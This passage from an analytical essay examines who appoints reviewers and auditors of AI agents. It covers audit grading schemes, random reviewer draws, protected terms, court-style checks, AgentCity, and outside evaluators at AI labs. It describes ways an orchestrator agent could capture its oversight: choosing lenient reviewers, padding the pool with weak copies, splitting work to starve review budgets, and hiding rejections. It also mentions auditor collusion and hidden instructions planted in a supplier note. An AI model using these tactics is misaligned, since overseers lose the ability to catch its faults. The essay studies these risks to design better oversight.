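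The dedicated reviewer in *ArcticSwarm* partly corresponds to V3. The system's other reviewers are closer to V1 and V2, because the orchestrator decided whether they could read other agents' posts during their earlier research tasks.

The tests would also detect the circle of three reviewers described earlier. If a bad review can get an agent replaced, each review counts as a dismissal link, and following those links from any agent leads to its own reviewer.

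### Ghanem and Al-Bander's three scores

A reviewer could pass all of these tests and still run on the same model as the agents it reviews, or read logs that those agents can alter. Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander address both problems in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, first published in September 2026, by giving an audit three scores, each from 0 to 3. The principal score depends on who controls the auditor, the substrate score on what technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and the evidence score on who could have altered the records without detection.

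| Score | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model version, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the agent cannot alter but the provider or operator can |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited party hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so later changes are detectable |
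| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and key checks that anyone can repeat | Records from protected hardware that proves which code produced them |

The audit's grade is the lowest of the three scores. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the audited company's own model on self-reported logs, the scores are 3, 0 and 0, so the grade is 0.

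Existing rules mostly cover the first column. For example, New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Ghanem and Al-Bander note that it defines an independent auditor only by the auditor's ties.

The principal score is much coarser than the power-by-power tests. V3 would probably get 1 both before and after the board moved V3's brief and dismissal to R, because V3 and O belong to the same organization throughout. But the tests don't cover V3's model, so the shop would need both methods. If V3 runs on the same model and tools as O, its substrate score is 0, and so is its grade.

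### The seven steps of an audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander set out a procedure whose results an outsider can check:

1. List the audited system's agents, tools, credentials and chains of delegation. If the auditor is itself an agent, list the same things for it.
2. Map who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party, and derive the principal score. Outsiders can compare the map with contracts and payment records.
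3. Compare the two sides' models, training data, tools, safety filters and hosting, and derive the substrate score.
4. Establish where each important record came from and what it covers. The weakest important record sets the evidence score.
5. Test the audited agent with attacks and difficult scenarios, using a system at least one substrate grade away from it.
6. Have a named person, with the authority to withhold it, sign the audit opinion.
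7. Publish the opinion with all three scores, the grade and how much of the evidence has a stated scope. Where someone has measured the auditor's detection and false-alarm rates, publish those too.

If a company withholds its model's lineage, the substrate score cannot exceed 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander call this rule "unknown is not independent". It is slightly more lenient than treating every unknown link as dependent, but it still removes the reward for secrecy. Lineage here means what was actually running. They cite a safety-filter package that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off, a fault that could not have been detected from its name and version number.

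The fourth step deals with records that are authentic but incomplete. In one set of web addresses that a verification company monitored, 82 readings may have been partial, and 74 of those had stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A signature on such a reading would be valid but cover only the beginning of the page. Each important record therefore has to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what it left out.

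The early transcripts in the inquiry into OpenAI's agents had the same weakness, since even an authentic set would have left out most of the activity. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the inquiry would probably get about 2 for principal, because METR was a separate organization working on OpenAI's terms. OpenAI redacted information about the research model, which would limit the substrate score to 1. The evidence score could hardly exceed 1 either, since OpenAI controlled the transcripts. The grade would be 1 at best, despite the investigators' candour.

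### The procurement example and the 5.9% result

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the scores with an agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags anything that does not match. They consider four faults:

- A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that stop the agent from flagging a mismatch.
- Someone submits a duplicate invoice with a different payee.
- An operator rewrites the log of flagged items afterwards.
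- The agent and its auditor secretly cooperate to suppress a finding.

In the first arrangement, the agent reports on itself and scores 0 on everything. In the second, the company's internal audit team runs a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. The scores are 1, 0 and 1, so the grade is still 0. In the third, an outside firm uses another vendor's model, a fixed-rule program to match the documents, and tamper-evident records from protected hardware. The scores are 2, 3 and 3, so the grade is 2.

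Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate how many of the faults that the agent missed each audit would find and report. For the internal audit, the calculation for either of the first two faults is:

1. Assume that the agent misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a cause that the same-family auditor shares. Under the common-cause model described earlier, the auditor then catches 9.9% of what the agent missed.
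2. Assume that the internal team reports 60% of what its auditor catches.
3. Multiply the two, which gives 0.6 × 9.9%, or 5.9%.

The audit catches none of the rewritten logs or secret cooperation, because detecting either requires tamper-evident records. Its detection rate averages 3.0% across the four faults. The outside firm's lowest rate for any fault is 77.3%, compared with zero for the audit.

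The 5.9% is calculated from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, a shared proportion of 90% and a reporting rate of 60%. They found that the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% as the shared proportion varies from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%. They also left out anything that human auditors might find for themselves, so the 5.9% covers only the second agent's contribution. The outside firm's figure is just as sensitive to assumptions. If the firm's fixed program helps only with the faults it directly checks, the worst case falls from 77.3% to 45.8%.

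The zero is more reliable, because an auditor cannot find a change that left no trace in the records it reads. It still depends on the assumption that those faults leave no other trace.

In this model, who appoints the auditor affects only the reporting rate. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume rates of 0%, 60%, 90% and 100% for principal scores of 0 to 3. Nobody has measured these rates for AI auditors, and 90% looks high for an auditor that the audited party hires and pays. Gujarat's old audit system worked that way, and its auditors reported only about one in eight violations of the limit for suspended particles.

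The comparison is rough, because some of those auditors probably never took the readings, and human incentives may not carry over to AI. But if the outside firm also reported one fault in eight, its worst case would fall from 77% to about 11%. This undermines Ghanem and Al-Bander's conclusion that an internal team with different technology beats an outside firm with the audited agent's own model by 51.6% to 8.9%. They assume that technology can change the catch rate almost ninefold, but that moving from an internal team to an outside firm raises reporting by only half. Their ranking may be right for AI auditors, but it largely follows from these assumptions.

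### The lowest score or the average

Ghanem and Al-Bander defend the lowest-score rule on the grounds that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one safeguard. A captured auditor can sign anything, an overseer that shares the agent's model can miss what the agent missed, and altered records can support any story. Strong safeguards elsewhere don't make up for the weak one, so an average would give too much credit.

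They tested this on all 64 combinations of scores, comparing each rule's rating with the worst case in their model after putting both on the same scale. The average overstated the protection in 59 combinations. The lowest score overstated it in 17 and understated it in 15. Multiplying the three scores overstated it in 10 and understated it in 22.

The table shows how the two main rules treat six of the combinations.

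| Audit | Scores | Average | Lowest | Worst case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 | 1 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Outside firm, different vendor's model, tamper-evident records | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2 | 45.8% |
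| Internal team, different technology, records from protected hardware | 1, 3, 3 | 2.33 | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different technology, records from protected hardware | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | 2 | 77.3% |

An audit that offers no protection in the worst case and one that catches and reports half the faults both average 2.33. Both also have a lowest score of 1, so grading by the lowest score avoids the false reassurance but still doesn't distinguish them. Grading this way also ranks the internal team in the fifth row below the outside firm in the fourth, although the internal team does slightly better in the model.

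The two rules rank audits about equally well. The rank correlation with the worst case, where 1 would be a perfect match, is 0.69 for the lowest score and 0.68 for the average. Even this near tie depends on assuming that self-review reports nothing. When Ghanem and Al-Bander let it report 20% of what it catches, the average did better, at 0.68 compared with 0.58 for the lowest score.

The test is also partly circular, since it measures the rule against a model in which failing on evidence alone can reduce protection to zero. It does not show that scores from separate scales are comparable, such as a 2 for principal and a 2 for substrate. Splitting one level of a scale into two would change some grades without any change to the audits.

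The case for the lowest score is therefore strongest when someone is trying to defeat the audit, or when a reader needs a quick warning about its weakest part. For choosing between audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend publishing all three scores and treating the grade as a summary. They propose replacing the assumed catch rates with measured ones by planting known faults in test agents and having auditors at each substrate level look for them. To replace the assumed reporting rates, researchers would also have to vary who appoints the auditor.

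## Designs that move appointment away from the reviewed agents

When the shop's board let the registry brief and dismiss V3 as well as choose it, V3 became independent of the orchestrator. That change combined several remedies, each of which removes a different link in the appointment lineage and can fail differently. Nobody has compared them in a working agent organization, so we can only infer the case for each from how it works and from experience with companies and courts.

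### An outside appointer

The simplest remedy is to let a party that the orchestrator cannot instruct or replace choose the reviewer. At the shop, a small program could take the finished refund fix, start a reviewer from the audit team's list and send the verdict straight to the person who signs off. This cuts the membership strand, so the orchestrator can no longer try several reviewers and keep the most lenient. The orchestrator still sets the mandate unless the program also supplies the brief.

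An outside appointer knows less about the job than the orchestrator does, and may send a reviewer that is good at web pages to check tax arithmetic. The orchestrator could help by describing the kind of reviewer it needs, but if the description is detailed enough, the orchestrator is in effect choosing the reviewer.

American stock exchanges tried a version of this remedy after the Enron scandal. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq proposed rules in 2002, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approved them in November 2003. The New York Stock Exchange requires a nominating committee of only independent directors. Nasdaq also accepts a vote by the independent directors alone. Both exempt companies in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors.

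Chief executives left the nominating committees as the rules required, and Guo and Masulis found that chief executives' dismissals then became more closely tied to company performance at the companies that had to change. But the rules govern who decides on nominations, so an executive may still suggest names. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Léo Apotheker, helped look for directors in 2011, when the company was subject to the New York Stock Exchange's rule.

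An agent organization can enforce the separation more strictly, because the registry can ignore any message from the orchestrator that names a reviewer. But whoever maintains the list, which someone still must, takes over much of the power to appoint.

### Drawing reviewers by lot

A lottery limits even the appointer's control over who reviews the work. The program draws a reviewer at random from a vetted pool, ideally after the orchestrator has submitted its work, so that the orchestrator cannot tailor the work to the reviewer. Gujarat now assigns its pollution auditors at random, although the experiment there could not isolate the effect of random assignment.

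Drawing reviewers at random achieves little if the pool itself is bad. Suppose the shop has 50 candidate reviewers, whose chances of catching a certain bug range evenly from 40% to 90%. A reviewer drawn at random from all 50 catches it 65% of the time on average. If the orchestrator has tested all 50 and chooses which ten go into the pool, it can pick the ten least likely to catch the bug. The draw is still random, but the average falls to about 45%.

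Partial control can do as much damage. Suppose the audit team admits ten reviewers that catch 65% on average, and the orchestrator may register others. If it added 40 copies of a reviewer that catches only 40%, the draw would pick a copy four times out of five, and the average would again be 45%. Even if the orchestrator could only refuse one draw from the original 50, it could bring the average down to about 59% by refusing whenever the first reviewer drawn was better than average.

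The audit team therefore has to control admission, count identical copies as one entry and accept refusals only for a documented reason. It also needs enough reviewers in each speciality, because if only three of the 50 understand tax, the orchestrator can largely predict who will review a refund fix.

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposes a related rule for agents that spend money and hire each other. An agent may delegate a task only to an agent that already holds its own certificate for work at that level. Any change to the certified agent's model voids the certificate, and certificates weaken with age. The system also carries out spot checks, with a probability at each step of:

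1 − e^(−*μt*)

Here *t* is the time since the last audit and *μ* sets how intensive the checks are. At *μ* = 0.1 per day, the chance of a check reaches about 50% a week after the last audit.

These rules would stop an orchestrator from filling the pool with untested reviewers, but it could still choose the most lenient certified reviewer. Baxi makes the delegating agent liable for its helper's violations. This liability gives the agent a good reason to hire a careful worker but a weaker reason to hire a strict reviewer, because strict review may leave the agent worse off than an undiscovered fault would.

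### Protected terms and separate budgets

A fixed term removes the dismissal part of the authority strand. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, has this kind of protection. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, meant to last six years. A legal entity belonging to the trust holds the members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the agreement of the trustees, who also serve fixed terms. Meta therefore cannot dismiss a member over a ruling, but it decides whether to add money to the trust, so the Board as a whole still depends on the company.

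An AI reviewer may not fear dismissal, so protecting its term matters mainly because it stops the orchestrator from swapping in another reviewer. The most useful rule is that a rejection stands until someone outside the orchestrator's control lifts it, because the orchestrator would then gain nothing by starting a new reviewer.

A protected term also makes a bad reviewer hard to remove. A long term gives the reviewed agents time to adapt, since an orchestrator that reuses whatever passed last time will gradually learn what the reviewer misses. Short terms with random replacement reduce the problem, provided the orchestrator cannot choose when a term ends.

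A separate budget stops the reviewed agents from cutting the reviewer's resources, but they may still be able to exhaust them. If the reviewer has 2 million tokens a day and needs 150,000 to review a change to the refund code properly, it can review 13 changes a day. An orchestrator that splits its work into 40 changes leaves the reviewer only 50,000 tokens for each. The budget could grow with the number of changes, but then the orchestrator would influence how much is spent on review.

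Using a reviewer from a different model family addresses model ancestry but leaves all three strands in place. The measured gains are real but often modest, and the company has to pay a second vendor and show it the company's code. A registry that already draws reviewers by lot can add this remedy by excluding the author's model from the draw, though this shrinks the pool.

### Committees appointed by the accused

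Courts in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, may accept an overseer with a tainted appointment, but only if the overseer proves its independence to them.

When a shareholder sues a company's directors on the company's behalf, the claim belongs to the company, so the board would normally decide whether to pursue it. But the board's own members are the defendants, so the board can appoint a special litigation committee of directors who are not accused. The committee investigates and may ask the court to dismiss the suit.

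In *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), a shareholder had sued ten of Zapata's officers and directors. Some of them were still on the board four years later when it appointed two new directors and made them the committee. The committee recommended ending the suit. The Delaware Supreme Court set out a test with two steps:

1. The company must prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The court does not presume any of this.
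2. If the company succeeds, the court may still apply its own business judgement and let the suit continue.

One reason the court gave for caution was that the committee's members were judging the colleagues who had appointed them, and might feel a "there but for the grace of God go I" empathy.

The Oracle case of 2003 applied the first step strictly. Shareholders accused Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, and three other directors of trading on inside information. The committee consisted of two Stanford professors who had joined the board after the trades. They interviewed 70 witnesses, wrote a report of more than 1,100 pages and found no case to pursue. But one defendant was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee members, another was an important donor to the university, and Ellison had been discussing large gifts to it. The judge ruled against the committee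 because it had not shown that its independence was beyond reasonable doubt despite these ties, though he did not find that the professors had acted in bad faith.

The next year the same court rejected the insider-trading claims against Ellison and Oracle's finance chief on the merits, so the committee may well have been right. The drawback of a strict test of independence is that sound work is sometimes discarded and has to be redone.

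A Delaware statute passed in March 2025 now requires courts to presume that a listed company's director is disinterested in a transaction if the director is not a party to it and the board has found that he or she meets the stock exchange's test of independence. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to rebut this. Nomination by someone with an interest in the transaction is not, by itself, evidence against the director, so appointment lineage alone cannot rebut the presumption. The Oracle professors would probably have passed the exchange's test, which mainly covers jobs, payments and family ties. The statute does not overrule *Zapata*, and it is less clear how far the presumption helps a committee that carries the burden of proof.

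The shop could copy the *Zapata* approach by letting the orchestrator appoint its own reviewer and having an outside checker examine a sample of approvals. For each sampled approval, the orchestrator would have to produce the reviewer's brief, its budget, and every verdict, including any the orchestrator discarded. If the checker examines a random 5% of approvals, an orchestrator that hid rejections in 60 jobs would escape notice about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰), assuming the records reveal what it did.

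This keeps the orchestrator's knowledge of the job and adds little delay. It suits changes the shop can undo, but not payments, which cannot be recalled by the time of the check. Delaware also relies on shareholders to bring complaints. None of the shop's agents has that role, so the random sample has to replace those complaints.

### AgentCity

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, April 2026) proposes dividing power in an economy of agents with many different owners. Agents vote on what work to do, ordinary software carries it out under contracts on a public blockchain, and people judge disputes. Agents set each task's budget, deadline and quality threshold. People set the rules of evaluation, such as how quickly old results stop counting towards an agent's reputation and when the software freezes a suspicious task. Ruan's earlier paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), argues that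 placing overseers and the agents they oversee in separate institutions prevents capture.

The division is imperfect because a quality threshold is part of the evaluation. Agents that wanted to pass review more easily could vote for low thresholds without changing any rule that people had set.

AgentCity's human panel has at least five members. Nobody may judge a case involving their own agent, or be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row. Each member puts down a deposit, which they can lose by a two-thirds vote. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing the panel would cost 67% to 80% of the value of the work at stake, and conclude that bribery would be irrational. With seven members who each deposit a seventh of that value, a briber would have to compensate five of them, which would cost 71% of the value. But someone who stood to gain the full value would still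 make a profit. A member who did not expect to be caught might also accept less than the deposit.

The design also relies on four non-voting "clerk" agents. They register members, run debates, brief voters on performance and turn decisions into contracts. Because the clerks come with the system, much of the power to appoint moves to whoever builds it. Ruan and Zhang assume the clerks are trustworthy and leave their possible corruption to future work.

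AgentCity has no experimental results yet, though a pilot with five agents and mock contracts showed that the set-up could run. The full experiment will compare four levels of governance, with 200 agents working for 200 rounds and ten runs at each level. Halfway through, the researchers will add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 of the most reputable agents and declare one finished project a failure. A second experiment will use up to 1,000 agents.

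Even a clear success would reveal little about appointment. A fixed decision rule will stand in for the human panel, and the last level adds the panel and financial incentives together, so either could explain an improvement. Ten runs are enough to reliably detect only very large differences. Ruan and Zhang also acknowledge that nothing in the design would help if the panel were corrupt and most agents hostile, and that redundant checks lose their value when the checking agents share a model.

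### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Each company then chose its own assessors.

| Company | Assessor | Agreed work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments by a team of six |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Testing models and their safeguards |
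| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers; six people for four months |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Of Anthropic's evaluators, METR has the most access and the broadest rights to publish. Its staff use the company's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them, under the terms in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

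Removing Anthropic's veto is an improvement. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that those terms let Anthropic block publication or redact anything, and that it redacted nothing. The disclosure is good evidence about this review, but it is weak evidence about how Anthropic would use a veto, because the public might never have heard of a review that it blocked.

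Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two have similar access but are appointed differently. Bank examiners are employed by a regulator and the bank cannot refuse them, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can presumably decline to invite it again.

Payment is an even weaker point. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole is too large to depend on one client, but Faculty, the specialist unit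 that leads the work, might.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Under Apollo's conditions, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, but it may ask to remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

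That last condition gives OpenAI considerable control over the most sensitive evidence, such as an engineer's remark that managers ignored a warning. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, though, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the pilot. METR's earlier inquiry suggests that this can work, since OpenAI supplied far more data after the investigators drafted a description of the gaps.

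The assessors' independence also varies. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises insights to the public as well as the company, but Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work. METR may depend less on any single company, because it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But only a few companies build frontier models, so losing access to one of them would still hurt METR.

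The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, could bring in more auditors. Anthropic, which signed it, says companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord. If each company hires its own auditor, it controls both who does the audit and the fee, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system.

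### Independent verification organizations

An independent verification organization would be a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Several American states have begun to create them, but mostly still let companies choose their evaluator. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency decide which organizations qualify, but does not require anyone to use one. Connecticut is starting a voluntary pilot with up to five organizations. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits by financially independent outside auditors, but the law does not specify who designates them. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by organizations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

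Licensing controls who enters the pool, but a company that may pick anyone in it can still look for its most lenient member. Kalkar and colleagues point to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had designated the agencies, but banks paid them to rate securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one could go to another.

Kalkar and colleagues propose to separate payment from choice:

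1. The law makes companies pay fees into a common fund in advance.
2. A designation body decides which organizations qualify for which kinds of work, and inspects the quality of what they do.
3. A fund administrator invites qualified organizations to bid, each with a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence it needs.
4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms assigns the work by rotation or competition. The company may object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but cannot choose.
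5. The administrator pays as the work reaches agreed stages, whatever the result. Finding more failures earns nothing extra.

An evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

This scheme covers more strands than any arrangement now in use, but most of the bodies it needs do not exist. The fund administrator would have separate governance but sit under the designation body, so a company that captured the designation body might influence both who enters the pool and who gets the work. The pool is also small, and Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that evaluators and AI companies' staff often share friends, careers and views about risk. Rotating work among a few such organizations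 would remove the financial tie but leave the kind of social ties that troubled the court in the Oracle case. Some of the paper's authors also work for organizations in the evaluation business, which could gain from the scheme.

### Who appoints the appointer

Every remedy so far relies on a new party, such as a registry, a committee or a fund administrator, and somebody has to appoint that party too. Leonid Hurwicz discussed this regress in "But Who Will Guard the Guardians?", his lecture for the 2007 Nobel prize in economics. Rules need enforcers, who can break the rules themselves and so need enforcers of their own. If every enforcer behaves only when watched, the regress never ends. Hurwicz thought it could end with people who enforce the rules out of conviction, because the enforcers below them would then have a selfish reason to comply.

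The simplest answer to the regress is to put a person at the root of the chain of appointments. Every chain in an agent organization already leads back to a person, so this only helps if that person wants the oversight to work. The developer who asked for the refund fix may mostly want to close the ticket. The head of internal audit is a better choice because they have less to gain from a quick approval and more to lose from a missed fault.

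The person at the root does not need to understand all the work. *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) models a principal above a chain of overseers. The principal sees only whether a policy succeeded and which people were dismissed by whom. Each overseer can use resources to find out what happened below, then keeps or dismisses the person directly below. A single overseer does little to make the agent at the bottom work harder. Adding a second can help, because it makes the first one's promise to reward effort and punish idleness more credible. Further overseers can help too, as long as the one at the top remains unsure how things will turn out.

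In the model, if overseers learn the outcome before they decide whether to investigate, none of them investigates, because each makes the decision that the level above will reward. The model assumes that overseers want to keep their posts, so applying it to AI is an inference. But its prediction is consistent with the earlier finding that AI verifiers became more lenient after seeing a passing result. The shop could hide test results from a reviewer until the reviewer has given a first verdict.

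Mutual checks avoid the need for a top overseer. AgentCity's agents, software and human panel each constrain the other two, and the design needs at least one of them to stay honest. This protects well against one bad party but poorly against a fault they all share, such as one that comes from using the same model. The circle of three reviewers had a further weakness because each agent could influence its own reviewer.

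Outside appeal depends less on who makes the appointments. Under *Zapata* the board may choose whomever it likes, because a court it did not choose will examine the result. One trustworthy body can then check many doubtful appointments. But the court is not entirely independent of the companies, which had some influence over the standard it uses to judge their directors. Delaware earns a large share of its revenue from companies registered there, and it passed the 2025 statute after several prominent ones had left or considered leaving.

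For an organization like the shop, outside appeal looks like the most worthwhile of the three designs, backed by a human at the root of the appointment chain. The checker can be small, as long as it draws its own sample and the orchestrator has no access to it. Mutual checks are a useful addition where the parties run on different models and keep no memory of each other.

### What distance costs

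*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that outside evaluators can be too far removed from a company's work to be useful. They have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such a test could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an outsider who sees only the model cannot judge those. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it hopes to do embedded evaluation itself, but the Hugging Face example is strong.

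The argument resembles the case for friendly boards, in which closeness brings better information. It supports putting assessors close to the evidence, but gives little reason to let the company choose them. A regulator or common fund could appoint an assessor who then works inside the company. This would still take time, since an unfamiliar assessor has to learn the systems. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between model releases at leading companies at about two months, so a four-month assessment could end two releases after it began.

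When an AI reviewer is appointed from outside, the software adds little delay, even with signed records. Most of the delay comes from involving people and from the extra reading a reviewer must do when it knows nothing about the job. The shop could limit outside appointments to work where mistakes are expensive. The orchestrator's own reviewer could approve a new button colour, while refund fixes go to a reviewer from the audit team's pool. The audit team would have to decide which changes belong in which group, because an orchestrator that could label the refund fix as cosmetic would again be choosing its own reviewer.
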